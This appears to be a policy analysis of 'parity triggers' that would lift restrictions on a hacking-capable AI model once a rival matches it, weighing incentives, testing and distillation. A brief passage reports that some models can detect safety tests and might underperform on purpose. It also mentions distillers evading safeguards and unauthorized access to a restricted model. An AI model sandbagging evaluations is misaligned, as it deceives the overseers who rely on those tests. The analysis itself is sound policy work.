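Whoever judges parity can mistakenly lift a restriction while the rival model is still well behind, which gives people who would misuse the model a better tool than they could get elsewhere. They can also keep a restriction after the rival has caught up, which shuts out legitimate users for little benefit.

Let C be the harm of wrongly lifting the restriction, D the cost of wrongly keeping it, and p the probability, given the evidence, that the rival has reached parity. The expected loss from lifting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss from keeping is p × D. Lifting is better when the first is smaller, which means when

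p > C / (C + D).

If C and D are equal, the judge should be more than 50% sure of parity before lifting the restriction, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil cases. The threshold rises to 80% if C is four times D, and to 90% if C is nine times D. A restriction on help with defacing websites might justify the civil standard, while one on help with attacks against hospitals would call for a much stricter one.

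The probability p isn't the same as the result of a statistical test. Suppose a test passes a truly equal rival 80% of the time and wrongly passes one that is worse by exactly the margin 5% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that the rival is one or the other. If the judge thought beforehand that parity had a 20% chance, a pass raises that to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80.

A judge who started at 50% would end at about 94%, while one who started at 10% would reach only 64%. Passing the same test could therefore justify lifting the restriction when other evidence already suggested that the rival had caught up, but not when there was little such evidence. Because the conclusion depends on the starting estimate, the judge should publish that estimate before seeing the results.

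C and D also depend on timing and the size of the gap. If open-weight models will match M within four months, wrongly lifting the restriction gives misusers a head start of at most four months, which may be much less harmful than giving them a capability they would never otherwise have. If the margin is ten points, lifting the restriction when a rival is eleven points behind is technically an error, but a small one.

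The judge can often run another test before choosing, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose C is 40 and D is 10, with D spread evenly over the ten months the restriction would otherwise last. At p = 0.85, lifting now has an expected loss of 6, and keeping the restriction for all ten months has an expected loss of 8.5. Waiting one month for a test that settled the question would have an expected loss of only about 0.85, so it would be better to wait. But a judge can repeat this argument every month, and if the new tests settle nothing, each delay harms legitimate users.

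Judges may also put too much weight on C. If criminals use M to attack a hospital a week after an agency lifts a restriction, everyone will know to blame the agency. But probably nobody will ever connect a restriction to an attack that happened because a hospital's security staff couldn't get M. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to keep restrictions too long. Publicly setting the ratio of C to D in advance would make that harder to do.

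The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It would be unfair to put the whole burden on whoever asks to end the restriction, because they usually can't test M. But if the developer carried all of it, anyone could force an expensive defense by making a weak claim.

A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof. The claimant would first have to produce reasonable evidence about the rival, such as strong results on a test that the rival's developer hadn't seen. M's developer would then have to give the judge access to M. If it refused, the judge could assume that M was no better than the rival. If it cooperated, the judge would lift the restriction only if p passed the published threshold. When C is larger than D, the restriction would therefore stay in place if the evidence were evenly balanced.

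### One body to measure, another to decide

Different bodies could supply the two parts of the formula, p and the ratio of C to D. Estimating p is a technical job, but choosing the ratio means weighing the interests of shut-out researchers against those of people who might be attacked, and engineers have no special authority to do that. A testing body could report p, with its uncertainty, and a regulator or panel could apply a ratio it had already published. Neither could then quietly change the result, and the regulator would have to explain any decision that didn't follow from the testers' figure.

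Liu admits that adding an outside assessor takes time and money. But the tests themselves can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 seven days after its release. Working this fast made the testing less thorough, since the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. A sensible schedule might allow two weeks for a preliminary result, six more for a full one and another two for the decision.

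Such a deadline needs a consequence for missing it, which the four-month limit in export law lacks. For a parity trigger, the restriction could lapse if the judge gave no answer in time, though the judge could take one short extension by publishing a reason. The default should depend on who caused the delay, so that a developer doesn't gain time by withholding access and a claimant doesn't win by sending its evidence late.

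Users who had been refused access should be able to appeal a decision to keep the restriction, and the developer should be able to appeal a decision to lift it. The rule would also need to specify whether the restriction stays in force during an appeal. If it always did, a developer could appeal just to prolong it by a few months. The appeal body could instead keep it in force only when the developer had a good chance of winning and the harm from lifting it would be hard to undo.

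### Whether a finding should be reversible

A developer can put a closed model back behind vetting, or switch it off as Anthropic did in June. AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses both options.

The harder it is to undo a mistaken decision to lift the restriction, the surer the judge needs to be that parity has been reached. Suppose C is four times D when the mistake can never be undone, so the threshold is 80%. If the judge could discover the mistake and restore vetting in time to prevent half the harm, C would be only twice D, and the threshold would fall to about 67%. If lifting the restriction meant publishing M's weights, C might be 19 times D, and the judge would need to be 95% sure.

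Restoring vetting would not undo all the harm. Criminals might already have used M to write working attacks, or trained another model on its outputs. Restoring vetting could also hurt honest customers, whose products built on M might suddenly stop working. A provisional period could limit both problems. For the first 60 days, say, the developer could let anyone use M but keep monitoring for misuse and tell customers that access might end.

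A reversal of the parity finding should rest on new evidence about the comparison, such as proof that the rival cheated on the test. Withdrawal of a closed rival model would also be a good reason, since misusers would no longer have the alternative, but withdrawal of an open-weight model would change very little. The body that made the finding should also decide whether to reverse it, using the same published threshold. Otherwise a developer that disliked the finding could lift its restriction for a week and then reimpose it.

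## Does the trigger give anyone a reason to speed up replication?

If a restriction ends when a rival model catches up, anyone who wants it to end has a reason to help a rival catch up. This probably makes little difference in most cases, because AI companies already have much stronger reasons to match each other. It matters most when an open-weight model is just short of parity, since someone could then close the gap cheaply.

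### What an earlier match would bring

If a rival model genuinely matched M, the restricted model, a few months early, each party would gain or lose something even without the trigger. The trigger would add to those gains and losses. Hidden and faked matches are a separate problem.

| Party | Effect of an earlier match without a trigger | What the trigger adds |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted developer | Loses its lead and perhaps some vetted customers | Can sell M to everyone sooner |
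| A closed rival that makes the match | Wins customers | Has to compete with M for unvetted customers |
| An open-weight developer that makes the match | Gains users and reputation | Loses users who had wanted M all along |
| Excluded customers | Get a substitute | Get M as well |
| The government that imposed the restriction | Has less preparation time and a smaller national lead | Loses its control over who uses M |

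How much the restricted developer gains from a trigger depends on who imposed the restriction. Anthropic could stop vetting Mythos users whenever it liked, so a trigger in its own policy would bring no new revenue, only a published rule to cite if something went wrong. For a developer under a government order, a rival matching its model might be the only way to get its market back. The gain also depends on how much the order covers. In late June, Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 to anyone, so it would have gained far more from an early match than a company that had lost only its customers for exploit development.

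Closed rivals and open-weight developers benefit from a competitor's restriction. Under a trigger, catching up ends that benefit, which slightly weakens their reason to hurry. An exception arises when two developers are both restricted under a rule that counts any competitor's model. If either one matches the other, the other's restriction ends, so both could gain from sharing methods. An open-weight developer that wants everyone to have the capability also has more reason to hurry, because a single release would make it available in both its own model and the restricted one.

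Excluded customers have the clearest reason to speed up replication. Few of them could train a leading model, but a security firm could retrain an open-weight model that was two points short of parity and publish the result. If the rule counted retrained versions, the firm would gain access to M by giving criminals a better hacking tool. But every other excluded customer would also gain access without doing the work, so each might wait for somebody else to do it.

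The trigger gives a government that wants to keep the restriction more reason to slow rivals down. Foreign governments can also affect when the restriction ends. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered published weights, they could keep an American model restricted for longer.

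### When helping a rival would pay

Let g be the number of months by which the restricted developer brings the match forward, and R the extra monthly revenue, after costs, from opening M. Let H be the cost of helping, including any legal risk, and L the value of the lead it gives up. Helping pays only if

g × R > H + L.

Suppose opening M would bring in $50 million a month, helping a rival would bring the match forward by three months, and the developer's lead is worth $200 million. The developer would gain $150 million by helping but lose the $200 million lead, so it wouldn't help even if helping were free.

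If help is free, the result reverses when R exceeds about $67 million a month or the lead is worth less than $150 million. The lead could easily be worth less than that if the developer already has a stronger model. Anthropic's partners already had Mythos 5 by late August, so a rival that matched only Mythos Preview would have taken little of Anthropic's lead. A lead is also worth little to a developer that expects another company to catch up within weeks.

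Bringing the match forward by five months instead of three seems to reverse the result as well, since five months at $50 million comes to $250 million. But the developer would then lose five months of its lead. If each month of the lead is worth V, L equals g × V, and the condition becomes

R > V + H/g.

In the example V is about $67 million, more than the $50 million from opening M. Each extra month therefore makes helping less attractive.

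The match itself may also lower R, because customers who can download an equal model won't pay as much for M. If competition cut R to $30 million a month, three months would bring in only $90 million. The developer most likely to help with replication is therefore one that is under a broad government restriction, has a brand customers prefer even to a free substitute, and has a better model in reserve.

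### Publishing methods and tolerating distillation

A developer could help rivals catch up without giving them weights or money, by publishing how it trained M to write exploits or by releasing the training exercises. Publishing research also attracts recruits and can help defenders, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the trigger had influenced the decision to publish.

Political support for open-weight models is similarly ambiguous. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open weights in July. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names later, but Anthropic had not signed by July 27. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. No parity trigger was in force when OpenAI signed the letter, but if one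 had been, critics would have suspected it of trying to get that restriction lifted.

The cheapest way for a developer to help rivals catch up would be to tolerate distillation. Distillers pay for their accounts, so ignoring them might even make money in the short run. But Anthropic has publicly opposed it. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic evidently thinks its lead is worth defending, although there was no trigger that would have benefited it if a rival caught up.

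### Can distillation produce a match in hacking?

Distillation is attractive because it skips much of the work of discovering how to make a model good at something. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. The three US agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and significantly reduced their development times and costs.

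It is harder to prove that a particular model depended on distillation. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

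A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record by building K3 in the 15 days after Fable's July 1 release, according to the Chinese news report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from 华尔街见闻. But Anthropic had also sold Fable for three days in June, about five weeks before K3 came out. Five weeks is very little time to build a large model from scratch, but it might be enough for some extra training on Fable's outputs.

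Even successful distillation may not copy the restricted capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored less than half as high as leading American models on ExploitBench. It suggested that Anthropic's classifiers had kept advanced hacking out of the answers K3 may have learned from. A developer distilling the public version would rarely see the skills that testers measured with the classifiers off.

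If that explanation is right, a trigger based on exploit development is hard to set off by distilling a public model. But by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 did far better than K3 on the same benchmark about a month later. Z.ai may have written its own hacking exercises, or got useful outputs by evading safeguards, which the US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing. Either way, blocking hacking requests on public models doesn't seem to delay a match for long. Vetting can fail too. Just Security noted that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

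The trigger could have a larger effect after it has fired. Once unvetted users can ask M to write exploits, rivals can train on the answers. A rival model that matches M on a test may still be worse at some kinds of attack, and its developer could use M's answers to close the gap. A developer that ends vetting should probably keep its limits on bulk extraction.

### Customers were already moving

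Effects of the restriction itself are easy to mistake for effects of the trigger. For example, customers who lose access to a closed model have a reason to switch to open-weight models, whether or not they would regain access when a rival model catches up.

The June restrictions prompted some customers to consider open models. In eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the co-founder of a music company said losing Fable was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. The article also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the June 12 order, and open models were already attracting customers with lower prices. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so the shift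 elsewhere may be smaller.

Rivals used the restrictions in their marketing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that by June 27, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security had launched products that they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's models. Sakana's Fugu coordinates several existing models, and 360 Security said its tool for finding flaws rivaled Mythos. The order was only two weeks old, so both companies had probably started work before it. It improved their sales pitch, but it's unlikely to be why they developed the products.

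National security is another reason to speed up replication. Just Security argued in the spring that restricting Mythos would give Chinese companies more reason to keep pace, because software in China would stay exposed to attacks that Glasswing's members could prepare for. Excluded American allies also had a reason to look for other suppliers.

Suppose an open-weight match would take 12 months if M were unrestricted, 10 months under a restriction with no end date, and 9.5 months under the same restriction with a trigger. In this invented example, the restriction speeds up the match by two months and the trigger by only another half month. The trigger could instead slow the match, because customers who expect to get M afterward have less reason to move permanently to a rival or to fund one. The evidence from the summer of 2026 can't settle this, since none of the restrictions had a parity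 trigger.

### The GPT-2 replications

People replicated OpenAI's language model GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it, even though there was no trigger to reward them. In February 2019 OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared uses such as fake news and impersonation. It released two intermediate-sized versions in May and August.

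Replicating GPT-2 turned out to be cheap. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described doing it as an undergraduate with about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of his own money and computing power donated by Google. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modeling built another version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the value of the cloud computing at about $50,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

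OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 was part of the motive for replicating it. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate, and they wanted to show that it wasn't. They also thought that publishing their model would help people detect and counter machine-written text. Leahy planned to publish his own model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

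If OpenAI had promised to release GPT-2 as soon as anyone published an equal model, Leahy's decision would have mattered more, because publishing his model would have led OpenAI to release the original too. That might have tempted someone who thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2 to publish, but it might equally have made a cautious student more reluctant.

Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made it pointless to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November, but as the last step of its original plan. It acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to the plan so that it could provide a test case of a complete staged release.

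Two students today could not train a model from scratch that matches Mythos. The closest modern equivalent is retraining a large open-weight model that someone else has already paid to train, so the most worrying case is an open-weight model just short of parity.

### Do bigger prizes make the trigger irrelevant?

But companies have much stronger reasons to replicate leading models. A model that matches the leaders can win customers in every industry and make a country less dependent on foreign technology. By comparison, a company such as Z.ai would gain very little from the chance to influence one rule about one model. The US agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos.

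The model of AI races in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports this reply but also suggests a danger. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The prize goes to whoever finishes first, whereas a parity trigger lifts a developer's restrictions only after a rival has caught up. A developer in such a race would rarely give up its lead to have its restrictions lifted.

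An earlier match could make the leader less careful. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e, between 0 and 1, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. With e at 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. Speeding up a match could therefore increase the risk from the leader's next model, even if nobody misuses the model that caught up.

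Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if no team knows any team's capability, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything. A judge who publishes parity scores would tell developers more about each other's capabilities. That seems a weak reason to keep the scores secret, because developers already publish many benchmark results, and real companies are not competing for a single prize that ends the race.

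The reply about bigger prizes is more convincing about why a company would build a strong general model than about why it would make that model good at hacking. Moonshot showed in October that a company can separate these decisions. It removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skill. AsiaOne reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

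Moonshot could therefore compete for most of the larger prize while giving up some hacking ability, and a fairly small incentive might affect how much it gives up. It says it aims to avoid publishing weights that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Read literally, this still allows it to match a restricted American model, but not surpass it.

### Should derived models count?

A rule could exclude from the trigger any model distilled from M, built on stolen weights or produced with help from M's developer. M's developer would then gain nothing by tolerating distillation, and a distiller could not end the restrictions on M by copying it.

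The drawback is that M would stay closed to legitimate users even though keeping it closed prevented little misuse. Criminals could still write exploits with the downloadable model that the judge ignored, regardless of how that model learned to write them.

The exclusion would also be hard to apply. The dispute over K3 shows how little people may agree about where a model's abilities came from, and a developer that wanted to keep its restriction could allege distillation every time a rival caught up. If the exclusion covered distillation from any American model, and the judge accepted the US agencies' account, it could disqualify most of the leading Chinese open-weight developers, and the trigger might almost never fire.

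It would be better to count the model, so that legitimate users still get M on time, and penalize the developer that helped. Suppose R is $90 million a month and the other figures in the example stay the same. By helping, the developer would bring in $270 million and lose a lead worth $200 million, for a profit of $70 million. A penalty of more than $70 million would remove the profit if the authorities always detected the help, but the penalty would have to exceed $140 million if they detected it only half the time. The rule could also require the developer to maintain reasonable defenses against distillation and to disclose any money or technical help it gives to possible comparators.

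A penalty would do less to deter excluded customers, because publishing an improved open-weight model is normally legal and often useful. Faster vetting would address their motive more directly. A security firm that can get M within two weeks of applying has little reason to spend money on a public hacking tool to end the restrictions on M.

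## Does the trigger give anyone a reason to hide a match or to fake one?

A parity trigger can give a rival a reason to hide a match, but mainly if the rule counts models that the public can't use. If it counts only models that anyone can download or buy, an unreleased model wouldn't end the restriction even if its abilities were known. The evidence that developers exaggerate is much stronger. In 2026 several made claims that independent testers contradicted or couldn't confirm, although a judge who tests the models is harder to mislead than a newspaper.

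### A closed rival decides whether to announce

Suppose a trigger ends the restriction on model M when any competitor matches it, and a company has just matched it privately with a closed model. Announcing the match and selling the model would bring the company $120 million. Keeping quiet would be worth $40 million, because the company could use the model for its own work while competitors didn't know they had to respond. Without the trigger, the company would announce the match.

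With a trigger, the announcement also lets M's developer sell M to everyone. If this costs the rival $25 million a month in lost customers, and an open-weight model would have ended the restriction four months later anyway, the announcement costs the rival $100 million.

| | Announce | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | $120 million | $40 million |
| With the trigger | $20 million | $40 million |

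Let A be the benefit of announcing before any effect of the trigger, S the value of secrecy, L the monthly loss from competing with M, and d the number of months by which the announcement brings forward the end of the restriction. Announcing pays only if

A > S + d × L.

In the example, concealment stops paying once A exceeds $140 million. Without the trigger, it would stop paying at $40 million.

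The result depends heavily on d. With A at $120 million, hiding a match is profitable only if announcing it would free M more than 3.2 months early. In 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two months later. If GLM-5.3 had counted as a match, d would have been about two months and the threshold $90 million, so a company in this position would have announced the match.

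Companies also have less reason to hide a match when several have caught up. One announcement ends the restriction, so a company that stays quiet while another announces a match gives up its own sales and still has to compete with M. A company can't hide a match for long while selling the model to the public, because the judge can buy access too. Concealment is most plausible when only one rival is well ahead of the open-weight developers and that rival can profit from using the model internally.

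### Secrecy in research races

Economists have studied a similar choice in patent races. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms competing to develop a product, such as a vaccine. Either firm can work with the old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and charge its rival for a license, or keep it secret.

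A firm that patents a discovery earns license fees but reveals that it is ahead. Its rival may then stop looking for the new technology and rush to finish with the old one, which strengthens the rival's position when they negotiate the fee. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when both the prize for winning is very large and a firm that kept a discovery secret has a good chance of being allowed to keep using it after someone else patents it. They disclose and license if the prize is moderate or secret users have weak protection.

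The rewards in AI are large, and a rival whose match ends the restrictions on M gets no license fee from M's developer. Both are reasons to hide a match. But the firms in the model are hiding a step toward a product, while a company that has matched M already has something to sell, so it loses more by staying silent.

A company that has matched M might also wait to announce it. Hopenhayn and Squintani study races in which nobody else can see a firm's breakthrough and the innovation grows in value afterward, so the firm must choose when to disclose it. A trigger would add a reason to delay, because M would stay restricted in the meantime. A rival might spend another two months improving its model, then announce something clearly better.

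Companies commonly announce technological breakthroughs, even though in surveys they rank secrecy at or near the top of their ways to protect inventions, ahead of patents (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025). AI companies need customers, recruits and investors, so they probably have stronger reasons than most to announce theirs.

### A match that a state keeps for itself

A government may value a hacking model most when nobody else knows it exists. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* set out three scenarios for the first Chinese model at the level of Mythos. The developer might publish it as usual, the government might limit it at first to ministries and trusted companies, or security agencies might secretly keep the full model while the public gets a weakened version. Four of the newsletter's writers put the chance of the last scenario at between 10% and 45%.

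Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was much closer to the first two scenarios, but it is weak evidence about whether a stronger model exists in secret. ChinaTalk points out that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Satellites can photograph a data center, but the images don't show which chips are inside or how heavily anyone uses them. Staff may be harder to hide, because China has few leading AI researchers and they tend to know one another.

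Chinese officials have considered keeping more of the country's AI at home. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that open releases had continued and that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and control. Webster thought the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

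If a hostile state secretly has a model that matches M, the case for restricting M weakens, but the restriction stays in place because nobody has announced a model for the judge to test. Suppose the restriction prevents 100 units of harm a year, 40 from that state and 60 from criminals, and causes 70 units of harm to defenders who can't use M. Once the state has its own equal model, the restriction prevents only 60 units of harm and still causes 70. The harm to defenders may even rise, because hospitals and smaller companies would face better attacks without the best tool for finding their own flaws.

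Opening M to everyone would be a poor response if criminals still had no equal model. Giving many more vetted defenders access, including those in allied countries, would help against the state and give criminals little benefit. An intelligence agency that learned of the secret model could ask the judge for an early review, but its report shouldn't end the restriction automatically, because outsiders couldn't check the evidence.

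### Who gains from a wrong score

A restricted developer that wants its market back could praise a rival in public, or put great effort into testing the rival and very little into testing M. A developer that likes the restriction could exaggerate how far ahead M is.

Even honest claims of this kind can be hard for outsiders to check. Tom's Hardware criticized Anthropic for saying that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws when contractors had manually reviewed only 198 reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in about 90% of those reports. If Anthropic chose the 198 at random, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the extrapolation was reasonable. But readers had to trust Anthropic about how it chose them, because it couldn't publish details of unfixed flaws.

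Open-weight developers can gain a lot from a reputation for having caught up. CAISI reported that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, although its models' reputation was surely only part of the reason. Under a parity trigger, an official finding that a Chinese open-weight model equaled Mythos would be excellent publicity for its developer, but it would also end the restrictions on a strong competitor. The developer would therefore do best by convincing customers of the match without convincing the judge.

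Regulation can push developers to understate what their models can do instead. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the export rules China proposed in October would cover 23 AI technologies, with advance registration for some exports while officials finish the list. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft partly targets top-ranked models. If the final rules depend on rankings, a Chinese developer that wants foreign customers might prefer to rank just below the cutoff. It could manage that by leaving its best hacking scores out of its launch report.

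A missing score is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a match. Z.ai reported no results on cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2, and the disputed June claims that the model equaled Mythos came from other people. Two months later, Z.ai published prominent cyber scores for GLM-5.3. The company may have become less cautious or just had better scores to show.

### How far claims and measurements have differed

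Most of the scores the public sees at launch come from the developer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) estimates that independent checks arrive weeks to months later. Investors and journalists may have formed their opinions by then.

Accurate scores can still mislead, as the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its numbers. The difference seems to come largely from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek's report left out. On CTF-Archive, the set of hacking puzzles,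 CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score at 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

A developer can easily find a test on which its model ties with the leaders. When CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3% on a broad knowledge test, almost the same as GPT-5's 89.8%. On the hacking test Cybench, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Moonshot could have truthfully advertised parity by citing only the first test.

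Contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions, is harder to prove. DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, and 16 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of moving programs from one programming language to another. The wider gap on the private test could be due to contamination, or DeepSeek V4 could be worse at PortBench's task.

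Statistical checks can help a little. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing benchmarks with one another to detect scores that inflate after a benchmark's publication. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fitted a line to 34 models' scores on SWE-Bench Verified and the science test GPQA Diamond:

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-Bench score + 46.4.

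A model that scores 80% on software repairs should score about 87% on science. But the 95% prediction interval extends 16 points in each direction, so even a perfect science score wouldn't look suspicious. A judge who compared the two scores to detect cheating would miss most inflated scores among the strongest models. Testing models on new private questions is a much better check.

Claims about tools that outsiders can't examine deserve the least weight. In June, for example, 360 Security presented a bug-finding tool as a rival to Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 (about 3%), and noted that Reuters couldn't verify these figures. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, conceded that Chinese base models were 20% to 30% behind American ones, but argued that 360's data and automation made up the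 difference. That could be true, since a good scaffold can help a lot.

Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined 360's earlier announcements in April. He told Insurance Journal (2026) that they suggested maturing capabilities, even if the company had overstated some of them. In it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*, he judged that 360's system fell short of Mythos and was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up individual stages of the work. Both assessments predate the June tool, so they don't show whether it matched Mythos. A judge should record no match until someone independent has tested the tool.

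Developers publish even less about safeguards, which also matter to the judge. China Economic Review (2026) summarized a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety results that researchers could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The count goes back to 2021 and presumably includes many minor models, and the companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

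A model might also underperform on purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

### Remedies

The simplest way to discourage rivals from hiding a match is to count only models that the public can use. A closed rival could then announce that a private model matches M without ending the restrictions on M, so the trigger would give it no reason to stay silent. Ignoring private matches does little harm, because people who would misuse those models can't access them. An open-weight developer could still delay releasing its model to keep M restricted, but it would lose users and publicity in the meantime.

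This remedy also makes exaggeration easier to detect, especially if the rule counts only open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai had no chance to give CAISI a special version. Any well-equipped laboratory can repeat such a test and dispute the result. With a closed model, the judge has to trust that the developer is providing the same model for the test that its customers use.

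Unannounced tests can reduce that problem. The judge could buy access through an ordinary account, run a sample of tasks and compare the results with those from the version the developer submitted. For M, the judge could ask a few vetted users to run the same tasks, without telling the developer which users it had asked. These tests would catch a developer that gave the judge an unusually weak or strong version. They wouldn't find a rival model that nobody outside the company can use.

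Confidential disclosure would let a rival tell the judge about a match without telling the public. If the rule counts private matches, the rival would still have its main reason to hide one. In the example, it would keep at most $40 million through secrecy but lose $100 million when the restriction on M ended, so it would rather say nothing. Competitors might also guess that someone had matched M when the restriction suddenly ended. Confidential disclosure works better under a rule that counts only public models. An open-weight developer could send its model to the judge a few weeks before publishing it, giving the judge time to prepare and defenders some warning.

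A reward could offset the rival's loss. With the same figures, a payment of more than $20 million would make a public announcement worthwhile, while confidential disclosure would require more than $100 million. Paying a company that much to help its competitor would be hard to defend, and the reward could also make it profitable to create a match that didn't yet exist. Small rewards for evidence about models that are already public make more sense. A university group might recover its costs only if the judge confirmed its results. Also paying for well-supported findings that a model has not reached parity would make the group less likely to look only for evidence of a match.

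Whistleblower protection is most useful inside companies. An engineer might know that a rival had hidden a match, or that M's developer had told staff to test it badly. A report like that can't prove parity, but the judge can use it to decide what to test and which records to demand. The law would have to protect employees who break a confidentiality agreement to inform the judge, while still letting companies punish those who leak the model. Such protection would help very little with a secret model in a hostile state, because anyone who reported it would risk far more than their job.

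## Is a parity trigger better than a fixed date?

A parity trigger is usually more accurate than a fixed date if the judge works quickly. A fixed date is easier to run and plan around, and harder to manipulate. Combining the two is probably best for most restrictions. But neither rule helps defenders who need the model before attackers have a similar one, so those defenders need a separate rule that gives them earlier access.

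### One restriction under three rules

Suppose an open-weight model will match M, the restricted model, after 4, 7 or 12 months, each equally likely. The drafters know these odds but not which case will happen. They could lift the restriction after seven months whatever happens, or use a parity trigger, with a judge who takes two months to confirm a match. They could also add a backstop to the trigger, so that the restriction ends after nine months or when the judge confirms a match, whichever comes first.

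| Rule | End if parity comes at month 4 | At month 7 | At month 12 | Average months too long | Average months too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Parity trigger | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 14 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Trigger with backstop | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The fixed date is three months late in the first case and five months early in the last. Averaged over the three cases, that is one month late and about 1.7 months early. The trigger is two months late in every case because of the judge.

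Late months shut out honest users for little benefit, while early months help misusers. If a late month costs L and an early month costs E, the expected costs are

- L + 1.67E for the fixed date,
- 2L for the trigger,
- 1.33L + E for the trigger with a backstop.

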